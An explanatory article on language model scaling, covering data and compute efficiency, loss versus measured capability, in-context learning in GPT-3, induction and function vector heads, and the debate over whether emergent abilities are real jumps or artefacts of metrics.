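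Better data may have contributed more than better models. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations. Improved data made training 12 times as efficient, and improved recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than double each year. That annual rate is far below Epoch AI's sixfold, but the experiments used at most 10^19 operations, about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and did not include post-training or companies' private methods. The small scale probably makes the recipes look less valuable than they are.

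Some private training methods seem to be much more efficient. The AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. That is about half the compute it took to train GPT-3.

Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, can improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post on whether AI companies should use loss to set limits on development. The table shows the figures that Faisal (2026) reports for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many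 benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

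Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 also use more computation when they answer, because they generate intermediate tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 350 billion for a model of GPT-3's size. The formula for training compute does not count this computation. Because reinforcement learning teaches these models to reason at length, the figures above combine the effect of that training with the effect of the extra computation used to answer. The combined effect has been large. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

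All this makes training compute a poor guide to how capable a model is. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan. Those models fall below the threshold at which California's law treats a foundation model as a frontier model, though 10^26 operations is about 300 times GPT-3's compute. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of them. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

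Outsiders often cannot tell what caused an improvement in a model's loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. But the test text came from OpenAI's own code, so a larger share of code in the training data could also have lowered the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can say how much of the acceleration came from scale. Measured capabilities did not accelerate as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic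 compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

### What a scaling law leaves out

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a test text, so a large change in one ability can barely affect it. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a smaller model gives these answers a probability of 1% while a larger one gives them 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.61 to 0.11, which lowers the average by only 0.0045. A scaling law could therefore predict the average very accurately without revealing that the model had learned arithmetic. Predicting scores on particular tasks takes further assumptions, and attempts have had mixed results.

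The average loss per token also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 100, the average is 2.0 when the passage has 50 tokens and 1.43 when it has 70, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing their losses per token would be misleading (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes avoids this problem, but the developers would still need to use the same test text.

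The laws are fits to data, and researchers do not agree on why they hold. One popular explanation is that language itself contains power laws. A few words are very common and a great many are rare, so a model might improve steadily as it learns rarer patterns. To test whether power laws in the data are necessary, Barkeshli and colleagues trained small Transformers on random walks through an artificial network of points. These data contained no power laws, but the loss still followed a power law in both N and D, so the structure of language cannot fully explain the scaling laws. Until researchers have a better explanation, they have little basis for saying how far beyond the measured range a law will hold.

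### The supply of text

Following Hoffmann's advice takes a lot of data, and developers may run out. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations. Developers who train smaller models on more tokens per parameter would reach the limit with much less compute.

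*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same data up to four times was almost as good as using new data, but that the benefit of further passes shrank towards nothing. Developers can also use private data and text generated by other models, neither of which is part of the 300 trillion. There is no sign in OpenAI's published losses that pretraining had stopped improving by late 2026, though it is unclear from them how much of the improvement depended on new text.

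## Learning a task from the prompt

A scaling law describes how well a model predicts text, but most users want to use that ability for other tasks. In-context learning means doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 to test this ability.

### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts

Suppose a user wants to translate English words into German. The prompt could be:

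```
Translate English to German.
bread = Brot
window = Fenster
river = Fluss
cloud =
```

The model predicts the next tokens as it would for any text, and the most likely continuation is "Wolke". This is a few-shot prompt because it contains several worked examples, or "shots". It would be a one-shot prompt if the "bread" line were its only example, and a zero-shot prompt if it contained only the instruction and the unfinished last line. Zero-shot prompts are the most convenient but can be ambiguous. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash", which leaves even a person unsure what the table should contain.

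Fine-tuning a model to translate words would take thousands of word pairs and produce a new version that translates without examples. A few-shot prompt doesn't change the model, so the user has to supply the examples again each time.

### GPT-3's results

Brown and colleagues tested all eight GPT-3 models with all three kinds of prompt. For few-shot prompts, they usually drew the examples at random from the task's training set. Between 10 and 100 examples typically fit into a prompt. On multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. They did not fine-tune any of the models.

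Larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. Averaged over 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, zero-shot performance rose steadily with model size, and few-shot performance rose faster. The average mixes very different tests, and Brown and colleagues do not treat it as a rigorous measure, but the same pattern appears in many individual tests. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, adding examples to the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10.

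The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter model, in percent.

| Test | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | Answer general-knowledge questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions | Answer detailed factual questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
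| SuperGLUE | Eight language-understanding tasks | – | – | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| WiC (part of SuperGLUE) | Decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | – | – | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| RACE-h | Answer high-school reading questions | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

The TriviaQA result is the most impressive of these. The earlier system that scored 68.0% was fine-tuned to answer questions and could search 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had only its parameters and the prompt.

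On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 narrowly beat a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, which scored 69.0. BERT-Large had trained on 125,000 labelled examples, whereas GPT-3 saw 32 per task. Prompting therefore avoided nearly all the work of collecting data, but GPT-3 scored 17 points below the best fine-tuned system.

GPT-3's score of 49.4% on WiC is no better than guessing, since each question has two possible answers. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings without success. GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that require comparing two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was partly because GPT-3 reads only from left to right. BERT-Large, which reads in both directions and has about one five-hundredth as many parameters, scored 69.6% on WiC after fine-tuning.

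### Test questions in the training data

Some of these scores could reflect memorization, because a faulty filter left test material in GPT-3's training data. To measure the effect, Brown and colleagues flagged every test question that shared a run of 13 words with the training data and rescored the model on the rest. They flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed.

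Overlap between test questions and GPT-3's training data was often harmless. The researchers flagged over 90% of the questions in three reading tests for possible overlap, but wherever they checked by hand, the training data contained the passage and not the questions and answers. The overlap was worse for the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The training data contained 132 of its 273 problems, and removing the flagged problems lowered the score by 2.6%. Removing flagged questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physics, lowered the score by 3 points. The score fell by a similar amount for a model one twenty-fifth the size, which had much less capacity to memorise, so the flagged questions may just have been easier. The researchers marked the Winograd and PIQA results as doubtful and dropped several tests that were almost entirely in the training data.

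This check makes it unlikely that memorised answers explain the overall results, but the unflagged questions might be easier than the rest, which would hide an effect of memorisation. The check also misses paraphrases because it searches for exact runs of words.

### Recognising a task or learning one

The three word pairs in the translation example only indicate which of the model's existing abilities the user wants, because they are too few to teach it German. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 also learned new tasks from a prompt, but thought the answer probably varied from task to task.

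Their best evidence for learning came from word puzzles they thought unlikely to appear in the training data. The few-shot prompts contained 100 examples.

| Puzzle | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted characters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
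| Rotate the letters back | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Reverse the letters | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-3 could hardly solve any of five word puzzles from an instruction alone, but examples greatly improved its results on four of them. The fifth was reversing a word, which none of the eight models could do. The puzzles are hard for GPT-3 because it processes tokens rather than letters. The improvement does not prove that GPT-3 learned the puzzles from the prompt, because the examples may only have clarified an instruction it had understood badly. GPT-3 also read definitions of invented words and then used the words correctly, and in this case the meanings had to come from the prompt. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote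 "We screeghed at each other for several minutes".

Experiments with random labels suggest that models recognise a task they already know, rather than learn it from the examples in the prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models, including GPT-3, examples with randomly chosen answers, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tests. If the models had been learning the task from the examples, random labels should have reduced accuracy much more. The examples apparently helped by showing the format, the kind of text and the possible answers.

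A model that can already classify reviews has little need for the labels in the prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the prompt. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers, while large ones tended to follow the reversed labels, so the large models could learn a rule from the prompt that contradicted their pretraining. Pan and colleagues (2023) measured task recognition and task learning separately, using random labels to test recognition and arbitrary symbols in place of meaningful labels to test learning. *AudioICL-Bench* (2026) summarises this research as showing that recognition soon stops improving, while learning appears in larger models and keeps improving with more examples. That would help explain why the gap between GPT-3's zero-shot and few-shot scores grew with model size.

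Some researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which the model weighs the tasks that could have produced the prompt:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(task) × P(prompt | task)

If a prompt begins "7 → 14", the task could be doubling or adding seven. A second example, "3 → 6", rules out adding seven. Choosing between tasks in this way is recognition when the candidates are a fixed list from pretraining, but the list need not be fixed. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) describes an experiment by Edelman and colleagues in which the rule for what follows each symbol kept changing during training. The models could not memorise a single rule, so they learned to infer it from counts in the prompt, which gave the best possible Bayesian predictions.

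*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a toy model to show how recognition can displace learning. The researchers trained a simple regression method on 16 tasks and then gave it examples of a new one. Early in training, its answers fitted the average of the 16 tasks. Later it recovered the new task almost exactly. With still more training, its answers moved towards whichever of the 16 was closest. This last change improved performance on the training objective, because every training prompt came from one of the 16 tasks. Variety in the training data seems to counteract the effect. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), another small-scale study, found that even a circuit for recognising tasks could handle new ones perfectly if the network was large enough and its training data diverse enough. Language models train on very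 diverse text, which may be why the boundary between recognition and learning is hard to find in them.

Another theory holds that the network carries out something like gradient descent while it reads the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed how this could work in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. Suppose the prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to find weights w such that w·xᵢ is close to yᵢ. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η, gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new x is then:

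w·x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

An attention layer without the softmax can compute exactly this sum, with xᵢ as the keys, yᵢ as the values and x as the query. The parameters do not change, because w exists only as a temporary result inside the network.

The derivation proves that attention can imitate a step of gradient descent on a simple problem, and small Transformers trained on such problems behaved much as the derivation predicts. This is weak evidence about GPT-3, which uses a softmax and was trained on ordinary text. A softmax can greatly change how attention learns. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues found in *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) that as the training data grows, attention with a softmax acquires a simple copying pattern suddenly, while attention without one acquires it gradually.

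Recent tests suggest that learning from a prompt remained much weaker than recognition at the start of 2026. *CL-bench* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, consists of tasks that depend on new material in the prompt. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of them on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to the current limit. *AudioICL-Bench* makes a similar point about models that process sound. Most of these models' reported successes were on tasks such as transcribing speech or identifying a language, which the models had met many times in training.

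### Induction heads

Researchers have also looked for the parts of the network that make in-context learning possible. Each layer of a Transformer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a type of head that continues repeated sequences. Suppose the text so far is "lamp fork tree lamp". An induction head makes "fork" a likely next token as follows:

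1. In an earlier layer, a different head copies information from each token to the position after it. The position of "fork" now also contains the information that "lamp" came before.
2. At the second "lamp", the induction head computes a query that matches positions preceded by "lamp". It therefore puts most of its attention on "fork".
3. The head copies "fork" towards the output, which raises the probability of "fork" as the next token.

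Once the program has appended "fork", the same steps produce "tree". The procedure works for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models also match similar tokens, and that this looser copying accounts for most in-context learning.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, early in training, and then stayed the same. Induction heads formed in the same period. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting the later appearances of "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

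Models with a single layer developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning, as expected if the circuit needs two layers. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key could include information about the previous token, which makes the circuit's first step unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models also improved at in-context learning. These results are better evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning than the timing of their appearance alone, but mainly for small models.

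The time at which induction heads form depends on how a developer trains the model. Aoyama and colleagues found that it does not depend on model size, and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens needed, where B is the number of passages in each batch and C is their length in tokens:

tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

This gives about 46 million tokens with 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per batch, and about 407 million with 512 passages. Differences in training setup may explain why earlier studies reported anything from 64 million tokens to several billion.

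The induction heads that form first do not always last. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked three models in the one-billion-parameter class. Two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit had appeared within the first 0.3–2% of training. But many other early heads later stopped performing induction and new ones took over, so the early and final circuits shared only about a third of their combined heads.

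### What happens when researchers remove the heads

In an ablation, researchers disable part of a trained network and measure what it can no longer do. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning, by their measure, disappeared. They had no ablation results for their largest models, and their evidence there was mostly correlational.

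In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, measuring accuracy on few-shot tasks. The output of a function vector head represents the task in the prompt. Averaging this output over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital, gives a function vector. The researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt so that they no longer matched the questions, then added the vector to the network's internal values. In most models, this restored most of the accuracy seen with correct examples. The vector probably selects an ability that the parameters already contain, which fits the recognition account.

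Removing function vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. Removing induction heads also reduced it, but some of those heads were also function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the strongest function vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The removal still raised the loss on tokens late in a passage, which is what Olsson and colleagues had measured. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for two different abilities. Induction heads help a model predict repeated text, but in larger models, few-shot tasks depend mainly on function vector heads.

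Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, seem to contradict this. They found that in models with up to a billion parameters, removing the top 2% of induction heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads. Overlap with function vector heads could explain the difference. They also found that adding repeated random sequences to the training data made induction heads more active but did not consistently improve few-shot scores.

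Ablating heads in a finished model cannot show whether the model needed induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt observed that many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, and they speculated that learning to copy was a step towards the more complex function vector mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a one-billion-parameter model with a loss that excluded tokens it could have copied from earlier in the passage, which made up 31.7% of the training text.

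A quarter of the way through training, the altered model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. But on 34 few-shot tasks whose answers require more than copying, it averaged 19.5% at the end of training, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the correct answer never appeared among the examples, the altered model did better, by 22.1% to 15.1%. Few-shot learning therefore does not require strong induction heads to form first, at least in models of this size. The altered model still had some weak induction heads, which may have helped.

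### Giving a model a new purpose

Fine-tuning requires access to the parameters and the hardware to train them, or the services of a company that has both, but prompting does not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a person can use a phone to adapt a commercial model running in the cloud. The developer does not have to approve the new task, prepare data for it or even know about it.

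GPT-3 could correct grammar and write news articles from examples in its prompt, without OpenAI training a separate version of the model for either task. Given one corrected sentence, it corrected the grammar of others, though it also deleted the word "cheap" from a sentence about renting a house cheaply. Given three news articles and a headline, it wrote a new article to match the headline. About 80 people tried to distinguish its articles from ones written by humans, and they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

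Learning from the prompt makes a pretrained model much more adaptable than BERT was. One set of parameters can serve many users with different purposes at the same time. However, the adaptation is temporary, and the examples take up space in every prompt. Developers also cannot list all the uses of a model before releasing it, which complicates safety testing. Olsson and colleagues add that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long prompt.

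## Emergent abilities and the dispute over sudden jumps

The ability to learn a task from the prompt was weak in GPT-2 and much stronger in GPT-3. Researchers often call such abilities emergent, but they use the word in at least four senses, so people who disagree about whether emergence is real may be talking about different things. The main dispute is whether certain abilities appear abruptly as models grow, or improve steadily and look abrupt only because of how researchers score them.

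### Four meanings of "emergent"

Bommasani and colleagues use "emergent" for any behaviour that comes from training. Nearly everything a language model does is emergent in this sense, including its grammar, regardless of the model's size.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On a task given in a few-shot prompt, this means that models score no better than guessing up to some scale and clearly better beyond it. A technique, such as a way of writing prompts, also counts if it helps only large models. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

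In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) treat abruptness as the main feature of emergent abilities. They observe that a model's general performance improves smoothly with scale, while its performance on a specific task can jump at a size nobody predicted. They compare this to the weather, which varies much more from day to day than seasonal averages do.

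Scientists who study complex systems use a stricter definition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) says a system has an emergent property when a new, simpler description of the whole is enough to predict its behaviour without tracking the parts. For example, an engineer can use bulk quantities such as mass and pressure to calculate how water flows, ignoring individual molecules. This definition does not require a jump. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that covers physics, biology and the social sciences, defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the whole has it and the parts do not. Wetness, for example, is a property of water but not of a single molecule. McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

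Two of GPT-3's abilities show how the definitions come apart. The table gives few-shot scores for five of the eight model sizes.

| Parameters | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | under 1% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | under 1% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | about 1% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 8% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 80% |

OpenAI did not program either ability, so both are emergent in Bommasani's sense. Addition also fits the definitions based on size and abruptness, but answering TriviaQA questions does not, because even the smallest model answered some and the score rose steadily from there. Wei and colleagues say that results like this one are "not necessarily emergent", even though GPT-3 set a record on the test.

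Some cases might satisfy the strict definition but not the one based on size. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a Transformer that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal representation of the board, which is the kind of compressed description Krakauer's group means. But the researchers found this representation without comparing models of different sizes. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete, partly because another study concluded that the network had instead learned a large collection of rules of thumb.

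A sudden jump does not by itself satisfy the strict definition of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last line, and nobody would call the resulting improvement emergent. In their view, to show emergence in a language model, researchers have to find a reorganisation inside the network as well as a better score.

### The reported jumps

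GPT-3's arithmetic is the best-known example of an emergent ability. OpenAI tested GPT-3 models of several sizes on 2,000 random problems of each type. The largest model got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit ones, about 25% of four-digit ones and 9–10% of five-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit problems. Memorised answers cannot explain the results, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions. The largest model also often failed to carry a one, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

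Ganguli and colleagues gave two more examples alongside this one. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions where guessing scores 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%. The version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%. Google's program-writing models improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, but the share of generated programs that solved the given problem then rose from 6% to 13% when the models doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters.

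Wei and colleagues collected many more examples. Several came from BIG-Bench, a collaborative set of more than 200 tests. On its arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10^23. At around the same scales, models began to unscramble words, convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling and answer questions in Persian.

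| Ability | Models | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | GPT-3 | 8% at 13 billion parameters | 80% at 175 billion |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Gopher | under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing programs | Google's program-writing models | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |
| Comparing word meanings (WiC) | GPT-3 and PaLM | chance level at 175 billion | well above chance at 540 billion |
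| Benefit from chain-of-thought prompts | LaMDA | none at smaller sizes | clear at 68 billion |

GPT-3's developers suspected that it failed at WiC partly because it reads only from left to right. Google's PaLM also reads only from left to right, but its largest version scored well above chance, so scale was enough to overcome the problem.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples in the prompt include the intermediate steps of a solution as well as the answer, and the model then writes out its own steps. On mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only for models trained with about 10^23 operations or more. Similarly, fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks but improved one with 68 billion.

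Each of these thresholds holds only for one family of models and one way of training them. Soon after the instruction result, other researchers got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture could be the reason.

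The measurements were also sparse. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and Gopher's second-largest version had about 7 billion, one-fortieth the size of the largest. A smooth curve would look like a jump if researchers measured it only at its two ends.

### The mirage argument

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Their argument has five steps:

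1. A model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, they assume a power law in the number of parameters N, where c is a positive constant and α is negative: loss(N) = (N/c)^α.
2. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token, so this probability also improves smoothly: p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α).
3. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has k tokens and errors in them are independent, then accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^k. This stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.
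4. A test with few questions cannot detect a very low accuracy, so small models seem to lack the ability altogether.
5. Researchers test only a few large models, so most of the climb can fall between two neighbouring points on the graph.

If these steps are right, a steady improvement in the model produces an apparent jump in the score. Suppose the answer has five tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
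|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at every step, but the share of perfect answers rises by 5 percentage points in the first step and by 26 in the last. A weaker model that gets each token right with probability 0.3 would produce a perfect answer 0.24% of the time, so on a test of 100 questions it would have a 78% chance of scoring zero.

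The same reasoning makes GPT-3's improvement in addition look much less sudden. If an answer has three digits and errors in them are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the accuracy for the whole answer. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93 per digit. Accuracy per digit doubled between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, before the supposed jump, and roughly doubled again over the following 13-fold increase in size. This calculation is rough because a model that fails to carry a one will often get neighbouring digits wrong together.

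Scores can jump even when answers are short, as on multiple-choice tests. A model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability, and otherwise none. With four options, a rise in the right option's probability from 24% to 28% can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the total score rises sharply.

### Three tests of the argument

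Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on arithmetic. They gave four models from the GPT-3 family problems in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and scored the same answers in two ways. Exact-match accuracy jumped, while token edit distance, which counts the tokens to add, remove or replace to correct an answer, improved smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional digit, as the formula predicts. But the four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the test cannot rule out a sharp change somewhere in the 26-fold gap between the last two.

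They then looked at which metrics the claimed cases had used. BIG-Bench has 39 preferred metrics, but in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, the jumps appeared under only four. More than 92% of the cases used either exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, or multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit or none. This percentage would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks used one of these two metrics. Better evidence comes from LaMDA, whose answers were public. On tasks where LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

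They also warned that chance alone could produce some of the examples. With at least 220 tasks, around 40 metrics and about 10 model families, researchers could draw tens of thousands of graphs, a few of which would probably contain a random jump. (The paper puts the number of graphs at about a million, but multiplying its own figures gives 88,000.)

For the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in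 a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how often this had happened with language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that only some of the earlier claims of emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that large language models may still have such abilities. They could not test Gopher, Chinchilla or the first PaLM because outsiders had no access to those models.

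### A threshold in the loss

Wei and colleagues had already considered the problem of metrics in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was improving even in small models whose scores were at chance level. They accepted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide such progress, but did not think this fully explained the jumps. It did not let them predict the scale at which scores would start to rise, and jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where small errors do not accumulate over a long answer.

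Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Then they plotted scores on 12 tests against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a larger one with the same loss. This helps explain why Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained on more tokens and better-filtered data, could beat GPT-3 on MMLU.

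On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose steadily. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

A threshold in loss would also produce one in model size. Suppose models train on a fixed number of tokens and their loss is L(N) = E + (N₀/N)^a, where E is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and a are positive constants. If an ability requires a loss below some value η, a model has it only when:

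N > N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/a)

Smaller models will seem to lack an emergent ability, even though loss falls smoothly as models grow. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining an emergent ability as one that is absent at a higher pretraining loss and present at a lower one.

To answer the mirage argument, Du and colleagues scored MMLU and C-Eval again with continuous metrics. The average probability of the right option stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would have expected, but Du and colleagues argue that this is misleading. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an expected Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 because it is less confident, although it is no better at identifying the right option. In their experiments,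 the score fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold.

This is good evidence that poor metrics do not explain every threshold. But performance improves gradually after the threshold, so the result does not show a sudden jump. Du and colleagues did not report continuous metrics for the word problems, so the mirage argument could still apply to those. The value of 2.2 holds only for their text and tokens, since losses on different data are not comparable.

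It is less clear why these four tests have a threshold. Du and colleagues think difficulty is a more likely reason than models having to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions before their knowledge can affect the score. RACE, one of the eight tests that improved from the start, has much the same format as MMLU. But RACE gives the model a passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from many school and professional subjects.

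### Differences between training runs

Studies of scaling usually train one model of each size. The result depends partly on chance, because a number called the seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models that differed only in their seeds and found that the results could fall into two separate groups.

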